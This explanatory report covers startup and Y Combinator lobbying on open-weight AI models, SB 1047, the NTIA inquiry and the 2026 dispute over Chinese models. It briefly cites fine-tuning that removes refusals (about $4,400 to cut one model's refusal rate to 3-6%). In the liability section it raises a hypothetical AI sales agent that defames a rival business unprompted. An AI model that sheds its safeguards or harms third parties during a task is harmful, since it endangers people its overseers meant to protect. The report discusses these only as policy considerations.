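# Startup coalitions and Y Combinator on open-weight models and AI regulation

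## Open-weight models, the federal inquiry and California's SB 1047

Since 2024, groups representing American startups have argued that much of the harm from regulating AI model developers would fall on small companies that develop no models. Many of those companies build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The groups say that if developers are held responsible for what others do with these models, they will stop releasing them, and that if the law requires developers to be able to shut the models down, they cannot release them at all. The argument developed that year during a federal inquiry into open-weight models and a fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It returned in 2026, when members of Congress objected to American companies building on Chinese models.

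### What a developer releases

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the output is what they want. Training is the expensive part, but a person who has the finished weights "does not need to train the model from scratch", as the Department of Commerce's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* put it.

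The developer of a closed model keeps the model file on its own servers. Paying customers send in text and get text back, and the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse requests, cut off customers or replace the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download, run and modify on their own machines, and cannot see how they use it. Users often fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task at a small fraction of the original cost. A startup might fine-tune a general model on insurance claims, while someone else might use the same technique to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

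People on all sides of the 2024 debate called these models "open source", though the term is not quite accurate. A programmer can read an open-source program's code, understand what it does, change it and rebuild it. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and the developer may keep the training data and training code private, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot reproduce it. The licenses can differ too, as with Meta's license for its Llama models, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Critics of SB 1047 who wrote of open source mostly meant open-weight models.

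A release also can't be undone, because even if the developer takes the file down, copies already downloaded keep working, even offline, and anyone who has one can post it again. The same is true of ordinary open-source software, but people who run a faulty program generally want the corrected version, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer one. This is why the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, spoke of irreversible harm from open models and did not think a line in the terms of service would remedy it, as reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024).

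### The speakers and their interests

Engine Advocacy is a nonprofit that lobbies for startups in Washington on AI, patents and privacy. Besides startups, its backers include Google, which has listed Engine among the policy groups it funds, without giving amounts. This funding does not make Engine wrong about what startups need, but Google's interests only partly overlap with those of a five-person company, because Google sells closed models, releases some open-weight ones, and was among the companies that mobilized against SB 1047.

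Y Combinator invests small sums in very young companies and takes them through a short program in batches. Airbnb, Stripe and DoorDash all started there. Garry Tan, a former founder and venture investor, has been its chief executive since 2023. Y Combinator owns a stake in each company it backs, and many of its recent ones sell AI products, so it gains directly when good models are cheap. It organized a letter from startup founders against SB 1047. Tan and other investors speak for what they call Little Tech, small technology companies as a political interest distinct from the largest firms. That distinction was hard to see on SB 1047, since Kohler also counts Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents.

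Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist who co-directs the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. She is best known for ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that helped set off the current wave of AI research. In August 2024, when she was already building her own AI startup, she published an op-ed against SB 1047, arguing mainly on behalf of universities and open-source developers.

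### The federal request for comment

The inquiry began with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and report back with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, carried out the work. NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on February 26 and gave the public 30 days to respond.

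Biden's order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Many models that startups download are smaller, and NTIA wrote that it wanted to hear about those as well.

NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most of them in several parts. It wanted to know how long open models take to match closed ones, how the risks of released weights compare with those of closed models and ordinary software, and how open weights affect competition. It also asked whether policy on open-source software offers any lessons, and whether hosting sites should refuse models that fail safety standards. In one part of the fifth question, it asked whether anyone could regain control of weights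 already in circulation, at what cost, and how reliably.

In the introduction to its request for comment, NTIA already accepted much of what startups would argue. It said that small businesses and "underfunded entrepreneurs" had used open models to innovate, and could be held back if only a few organizations had access. It also noted the falling cost of fine-tuning, which helps malicious users as much as honest ones. Engine was among those who responded, and NTIA's report that July recommended no immediate restrictions.

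### SB 1047, version by version

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to the largest and most expensive models, which it called "covered models", and set the size threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, training the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as many.

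The final version of the bill required the developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol before training the model and to test it before release. It barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a human did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

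Critics of SB 1047 were often attacking different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between its introduction and its final passage. The Senate passed the May 16 text on May 21, 32 to 1. Wiener amended the bill on June 5, and the Assembly privacy committee amended it on June 20. The July 3 version was current when Li's op-ed appeared. The bill changed again in August before the Assembly passed it on August 28 and the Senate agreed the next day, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported.

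| | Passed by the Senate, May | Amended, June 5 and June 20 | Finally passed, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size threshold** | Over 10^26 FLOP, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size; no minimum cost | June 5: over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing cost | Same; a state agency may change the FLOP figure from 2027 |
| **Fine-tuning** | A modified copy remains a derivative of the original, however much fine-tuning it gets | June 5: fine-tuning with over 25% of the original computing makes a new model. June 20: 3 × 10^25 FLOP makes a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million makes a new covered model |
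| **Safety certification** | Yearly, under penalty of perjury; exemption if the developer can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | June 5: "reasonable assurance" suffices for the exemption. June 20: exemption removed, perjury clause kept | Yearly statement of compliance, no perjury clause; standard of "reasonable care"; outside audits from 2026 |
| **Shutdown** | All copies and derivatives in the control of "a person" | June 5: copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster; models under standard public licenses exempt. June 20: the model, plus derivatives the developer controls | Training, plus models and derivatives the developer controls |
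| **Liability** | Damages, court orders, and a penalty of up to 10% of development cost without labor (30% for repeats) | June 5: penalty becomes a share of the cost of training compute | Damages and court orders; the penalty applies only after actual harm or an imminent threat |
| **Enforcing body** | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology; Attorney General sues | June 20: Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | Attorney General; Division dropped; nine-member board approves changes to thresholds |

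The Senate's size test would have covered more models each year. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to match a 2024 model, so a modest company could eventually have trained a covered model for far less than $100 million. The June 5 amendment prevented this by requiring that a model meet both the computing and the cost thresholds. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who wanted a strong bill, called this the big change. Only the legislature could lower the $100 million figure afterwards.

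Under the fine-tuning rule, the original developer kept its duties for an altered model unless the fine-tuning exceeded a set threshold, in which case the company doing it became a developer itself. At the rate implied by the main threshold, $100 million for 10^26 operations, the June 20 fine-tuning threshold works out to about $30 million, far beyond the means of most startups. The August amendments added a $10 million floor that no agency could change, and the bill's backers stated in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone spending less had no obligations.

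That protected startups but left the original developer exposed, and the Assembly privacy committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range. In its analysis, the committee cited leaked figures indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It compared them with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the training total.

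The California Legislature's final text, drafted in August, oddly defines a fine-tuned derivative as one whose fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is not a derivative. A court might well have read the definition differently, and the developer would still have been responsible if the original model had materially enabled the harm.

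The certification rules changed most. Under the Senate version, a developer could avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer cannot test a model before it exists, and the committee agreed and removed the exemption. The perjury clause remained until August. Under it, an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate would have risked criminal prosecution, in addition to anything the company might owe.

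The Senate version's shutdown duty referred to "a person", which could have meant anybody, including a stranger with a downloaded copy. The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) confined the duty to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models whose owners license them to anyone without negotiation, as is usual for open-weight models. The Chamber of Commerce found the exemption hard to interpret. The committee replaced it, assuring open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The new definition still listed "a covered model" without adding that the developer must control it. But the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the duty applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them, so the assurance was probably sound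 even before the August text added the missing words.

One shutdown duty extended beyond the developer to cloud companies. They had to be able to cut off any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, but very few startups rent that much.

Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. Only the Attorney General could sue for these, but the bill left existing law in place, so ordinary lawsuits were still possible. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability onto users in exchange for access. This constrained open-weight developers, because the license is usually their only agreement with the people who download their models.

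### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argues that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It also criticizes the bill for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

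Newsom did not mention open models, startups, the shutdown rule or liability. His complaint about high-risk settings resembles industry groups' earlier argument that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. But a law that followed his main objection, about small models, could have covered some of the startups that the bill's size threshold excluded.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group to draft a framework for regulating the most advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which covers Wiener's successor bill. Li was one of the experts Newsom chose to advise the state.

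## Do startups depend on open-weight models?

The case against regulating model developers begins with the claim that startups need open-weight models, which Engine (2024) made in comments to NTIA on March 27, 2024. Engine wrote that computing is the largest cost of developing AI and that some startups spend more than 80% of the capital they have raised on it. Open models save startups part of the cost of building a model, which leaves them money for what makes their product different. Using AI to break the law is already illegal, and Engine concluded that rules should apply to how people use AI and should be the same for open and closed models.

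### Engine's evidence

The 80% figure comes from an April 2023 article by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI startups, so it sees their accounts and also gains from policies that favor them. Engine did not say how many startups it meant by "some."

A bigger problem is that the figure measures what startups spend on computing, not what open models save them. A startup that downloads a model avoids the cost of training one, but so does a startup that pays for a closed model, and the first startup still pays for the machines that run its model. For most young companies, the realistic alternative to an open model is a subscription to a closed one. The benefit of the open model is therefore the difference between those two bills, plus whatever else it makes possible, such as keeping customers' data in-house. Engine gave no figures for the difference in cost.

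Engine cited a January 2023 study it had produced with the research arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon. It used the study to argue that open-source software had helped cut the cost of starting a software company by multiple orders of magnitude, and it expected openness in AI to have the same effect. The analogy partly holds, since in both cases a small company starts from someone else's finished work. But an ordinary open-source program costs very little to run, while a large AI model needs expensive chips every time someone uses it.

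Engine also linked to nine of its own profiles of startups using AI, including one that monitors the health of bees and one that detects when an elderly person falls. All nine date from November 2020 to January 2023, before Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, so they are weak evidence about the kind of model NTIA was asking about. Engine's most relevant evidence was a link to a trade site's list of eight recently funded startups based on open-source AI. Engine acknowledged that some startups build specialized models, some license other companies' models, some fine-tune open ones, and some do a mixture.

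Other groups speaking for startups also wrote to NTIA. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* counts 362 comments and summarizes several dozen. Y Combinator wrote that it had seen a growing number of startups build on open models. Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about general claims that open models are risky, especially from AI companies that want protection from competition. Both are investors describing their own portfolios. Their testimony is useful, but neither summary includes any figures.

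### Rules on use

Engine gave racial discrimination as an example of a harm that existing law already covers. Someone who uses AI to discriminate violates civil rights law whether the model is open or closed, and the Justice Department can act either way. Engine added that openness might help outsiders find the fault that led to a biased result.

Relying on existing law works well when the user is a known company with money and a reputation to lose. It works less well against a cyberattack from abroad, which is also illegal but goes unpunished if nobody can find the attacker. Existing law also acts mostly after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a mass-casualty attack. Engine's comments address neither problem.

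Regulating use could also be a problem for startups, because the duties would fall on whoever offers AI to customers, as many startups do. The software company Databricks explicitly recommended in its comments to NTIA that obligations focus on the deployer. SB 1047, by contrast, put nearly all its duties on developers able to spend $100 million on training a model. A startup whose AI screens job applicants might well have found SB 1047 easier to comply with than rules on use.

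A rule that treats open and closed models the same can still burden their developers unequally. For example, if a rule requires every developer to monitor its users, only the developer of a closed model can comply.

On July 30, NTIA (2024) recommended against immediately restricting the release of weights, even for the largest models. It also proposed a federal program to collect evidence of risks and benefits and act on it, including through "restrictions on model weight availability, if warranted". Such restrictions would apply only to open models, so NTIA gave Engine the result it wanted for now without accepting the principle that open and closed models should face the same rules.

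### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

The threat to startups' supply of models was hypothetical in 2024 but looked more real in 2026, when it involved Chinese models.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Startups had been using Chinese models for routine work because they were cheap and good enough. With K3, they could download a model close to the best American ones. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3 made that lead look less secure, though coding tests don't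 measure those capabilities.

K3 is free to download but not to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most startups would have to rent access from a company that hosts the model.

Within days, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on K3 and other advanced Chinese models at the request of American AI labs. Politico reported that the Commerce Department would not act soon. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open weight models* (2026) relayed both reports.

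On July 22 a new group, the Little Tech Association, sent a letter to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Nearly 200 companies signed it, including Y Combinator. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They wanted the United States to produce its own leading open-weight models and to let American companies keep using "open models already available worldwide", as quoted in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

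Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the association, predicted that under a ban "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die". Doshi then made a different prediction, that "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic". A company that switches to Anthropic has higher costs, but it goes out of business only if its customers won't cover them. That may be true of some companies with thin margins, but Doshi gave no count of them. The list had fewer than 200 signatories, so "hundreds" would have to include many companies that had not signed.

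The Next Web reported that a White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said the administration had not seriously discussed a blanket ban. Narrower measures remained possible, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing sanctions on companies that steal American intellectual property. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had copied capabilities from Anthropic's Fable and trained K3 on banned Nvidia servers.

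Two days after the startups' letters, larger companies published their own. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Microsoft. They repeated Engine's cost argument but made the better comparison, saying that open weights let a startup avoid both training a model from scratch and "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They also conceded that, after release, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can examine.

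The letter never mentions China. A company could sign it in support of American open-weight models without taking a position on Kimi K3.

### Where OpenAI stood

Reports from that week conflict on OpenAI's position. The Next Web named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies pushing hardest for curbs on Chinese models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published July 22, made a similar claim. Yet OpenAI's name is on the expanded version of the open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

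OpenAI was not among the original 25 signatories on Friday, July 24. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. OpenAI's public statements before then had been mixed. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, argued that the government should create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese open-weight models, but retracted this after criticism. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly reject a ban, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

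By the end of July, OpenAI publicly supported open weights, but it still opposed the copying of its models and asked for federal evaluation. The open letter allows for both of those positions. OpenAI's signature doesn't settle whether it privately asked for a ban, as the early reports about American labs might suggest.

Anthropic did not sign. In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups. His position is close to Engine's demand for equal treatment, except that the testing requirement would apply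 to the model itself, before anyone uses it.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defense would take years even in the best case.

### Distillation and the price premium

Much of the anger at Chinese developers was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow, and come within a few months of the best American models.

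On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

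Three days later CNBC published Garry Tan's response to calls for action: "I would do nothing." Tan suggested there could be "an American distillation regime" and explained the idea to TechCrunch. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes both interviews. Tan wants smaller American labs to be able to train open-weight models on the outputs of closed ones, as paying customers and without stolen credentials. The closed labs' terms of service prevent this, and Tan thinks the government could help loosen them. He thinks labs overreach when they dictate what customers do with the answers they buy, particularly when the labs trained on other people's work without asking.

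The venture firm Sequoia Capital points out that under the current rules, an American company can lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model that may contain capabilities taken from Claude or GPT, but is not allowed to learn from Claude or GPT directly. Tan's proposal would allow companies to do so and give startups an American source of cheap models. Sequoia also notes that distillation does not explain all of China's lead in open models, since Chinese labs have excellent researchers and plenty of computing power, so the proposal might not close the gap.

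Tan's condition was that frontier models keep enough of a price premium for their developers' business to remain feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Developers can charge a premium because nothing cheaper is as good, and distillation makes cheaper models better. If distillation works too well, the frontier labs can't recover the cost of the next model, and there is less to distill. Tan called the balance "a tightrope" but named no price, delay or license fee that would maintain it. Tan's greater fear is that a single company gets far ahead of everyone else, and on that view some damage to the labs' profits is acceptable.

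Anthropic's other objection is that safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. A closed developer's traffic filters and account bans run on its own servers, so they do not apply to a model trained on copied answers, and a model's trained refusals are easy to remove once its weights are public. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to reduce the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. An American model distilled under Tan's regime and released openly would have the same weakness. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would make startups less dependent on China but would do little to prevent misuse.

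### What the House chairs found

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They largely agreed with the startups about dependence, but considered it the danger. They compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it.

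Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognized the base model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

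DoorDash's answers are the most direct evidence on dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the company could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. That is far from instant death, but DoorDash is a large company with engineers to spare, and the replacements may not cost the same. Anysphere's position is probably closer to what startups fear, because its flagship product is built on a Chinese model.

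The chairmen also warned that cheap access might not last. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep running a copy it has already downloaded, but that copy will fall behind newer models.

### Usage and prices

Usage statistics don't measure dependence very well. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The venture firm Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* cautions that such rankings leave out the traffic of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own applications, which would far exceed OpenRouter's. OpenRouter is also built for switching between models, so developers there can presumably replace the popular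 ones easily.

The House chairmen cite a figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. This can overstate companies' use, because it includes downloads by hobbyists and researchers, and a downloaded model may never be used. It can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and run it millions of times.

Price is better evidence, if open models are compared with the closed models startups would otherwise use. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the open letter, told Axios that for many routine tasks cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also sell small, cheap models, and a startup that lost its open model would buy one of those for routine work.

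Closed models have become much cheaper too. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which already ranked above the original GPT-4 in users' preferences. This weakens the claim that startups need open models to afford a given level of quality. It is weaker evidence that startups could do without open models altogether, because competition from them may be one reason closed models got cheaper. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a coding company that signed the open letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". If so, they benefit even startups that have never downloaded a model, and a ban would cost those startups money. Nobody has separated this effect from those of better chips and training methods.

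The evidence supports a narrower claim than Doshi's. Many companies save money by using open-weight models, and those that have built one into their product would need months to replace it. Whether hundreds would fail depends on their margins, which the startup groups have not published, and on what other models they could download. Meta, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines offer American open-weight models, but the best American one placed tenth in the latest ranking the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

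### The policy in December 2026

American companies could still use Chinese open-weight models in early December 2026. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen recommended barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommended an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. The proposed restrictions depend on both a model's origin and its use, so they partly follow Engine's principle. A startup could keep using Chinese models in products for restaurants, but not in contract work for the Pentagon. The chairmen also asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. The signatories of the July 24 open letter had called for wider access to computing for startups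 and researchers.

The administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The administration wanted to discourage companies from relying on the models but avoid angering industry or Beijing.

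## Should developers answer for misuse? Y Combinator's letter and the reply

Startups that build on another company's model have an interest in the rules that company must follow. Startup groups gave this reason for their concern about SB 1047 in 2024, though the bill placed almost no duties on startups themselves. They argued that fewer companies would build or release models if developers had to answer for what strangers did with them.

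### The letter and its signatories

Y Combinator first took a public position on SB 1047 on June 21, 2024, when it released an open letter opposing the bill. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* reported that more than 140 founders of AI startups had signed. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and called it the voice of Little Tech.

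Other outlets described the signatories differently. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) cites Politico for a figure of roughly 140 startups, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports more than 140 companies. Politico's version is probably right, since Silicon Republic relied on it. Startups often have two or three founders, so the number of companies may have been well below 140. The founders also had little time to read the bill. If the 48 hours ended with publication, they signed just as the Assembly privacy committee's rewritten text came out on June 20.

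Wiener (2024) replied on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. a16z is Andreessen Horowitz, which had been running its own campaign against the bill. Wiener wrote that he had asked Y Combinator for advice in 2023, before introducing the bill, and was still waiting for a detailed proposal. A few days later, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

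### Liability for other people's crimes

The founders mainly argued that the blame for misuse belongs to "those who abuse these tools" and not to the companies that built them. They said that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that making developers liable would therefore discourage investment in research.

Wiener answered that injured people could already sue a model's developer, large or small, in California and in most if not all other states. He described the liability under SB 1047 as far narrower, because only the Attorney General could sue, and only if the developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

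Existing law does allow such lawsuits. To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury. Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, which summarizes a Lawfare article, makes the same point as Wiener, that courts don't need a new statute to hear these claims against AI developers. Winning would be hard, though. If a criminal used the model deliberately, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and the outcome then depends largely on whether the crime was foreseeable.

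a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's reply to Wiener of August 2, argued that existing liability is limited because a contract usually governs the use of software, and courts won't generally allow a negligence claim for purely financial losses that the contract covers. That is a real limit on suits by customers. It has little to do with the harms in SB 1047, whose victims would mostly be people who were killed or injured and had never agreed to any contract with the developer.

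The bill did add to the liability of the developers it covered. The text as of June 20, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it could "cause or enable" a critical harm. A developer could therefore break the law by making someone else's attack possible, and could not argue that it owed the victims no duty. Wiener was also wrong that a catastrophe had to come first, because the Attorney General could seek damages or a shutdown order over an imminent threat. The committee listed the civil penalty separately, apparently without requiring even an imminent threat.

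So Wiener was right that startups faced no new liability, and Andreessen Horowitz was right that the largest developers did. That does not settle whether the largest developers should have faced it. Some harms have no malicious user to blame. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, asks who would be responsible if a company's AI sales agent, without being asked to, defamed a rival business while trying to win over a customer.

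In a later guide to AI liability, a16z took a milder position than the founders had. It wanted penalties in proportion to the harm and objected to imposing them on people "not primarily responsible" for it. That position would allow a developer to bear a smaller share of the liability, which the founders' letter did not.

### Could developers go to jail?

The founders also wrote that the bill's perjury clause meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They said no other product faces this standard.

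Wiener called the claim false and irresponsible. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. He had already told Politico in June that it was "completely and utterly untrue" that founders risked prison.

Under the June 20 text, a developer had to certify its compliance within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and then every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, which had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. An officer who did this honestly but missed a danger would not have committed perjury, so the founders' claim was wrong.

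The worry about perjury had some basis, because the officer would be swearing to an opinion about the future. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, made this objection in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). He thought perjury made sense for statements about the past, but asked how anyone could prove that their view of a risk would match that of a judge and jury ten years later. Section 125 of California's penal code gives the objection some support, because it treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who simply certified that a model was safe would have risked perjury, while one who described the tests and their limits would have had little to fear.

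a16z predicted what lawyers would do about that. They would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, as companies do in financial disclosures, and the certificates would become less useful to the state. This is a better objection than the one about jail, since it holds even if no prosecutor ever brings a case.

Engine complained on August 6 that certifying a model's safety before training it would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". That criticism was accurate for the exemption in the Senate version, but the committee had removed the exemption in June. By August, the bill required developers to write a protocol before training that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. Developers still had to make a forecast, but they did not have to swear to it in advance.

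Tech Policy Press lists the replacement of criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones among the main amendments of August 15.

### Search engines and other ordinary software

The founders warned that SB 1047 might apply to Google's search algorithm or a social media feed, and that courts could easily extend it to "even pedestrian software". Wiener replied that the bill did not contain "frontier model", the term they objected to. The term did appear in the bill's title and in the name of the new regulator, but no duty depended on it.

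The bill's duties depended on two other definitions. The first described an artificial intelligence model very broadly, as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A program that recommends videos would fit. The founders' reading left out the second definition, which limited the bill to models that also passed the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. In June 2024, no publicly released model had used that much computing.

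a16z found real vagueness elsewhere. The bill explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty, which left a wide range below that. Courts interpret words like "reasonable" all the time, but they do so by comparing cases, and there were no earlier cases about AI models of this size. The first few developers would have had to guess.

### Would companies leave California?

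The founders argued that companies outside California would escape the bill, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener answered that the bill, like California's data privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. He dismissed rival technology centers, writing that "Miami and Austin are not a thing", and argued that no large AI company was likely to give up the fifth-largest economy in the world.

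a16z pointed out that the bill contained no such rule, and the text supports this. It defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, with no mention of doing business in California, and the definition was still silent on location when the bill finally passed. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature indicates otherwise. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving.

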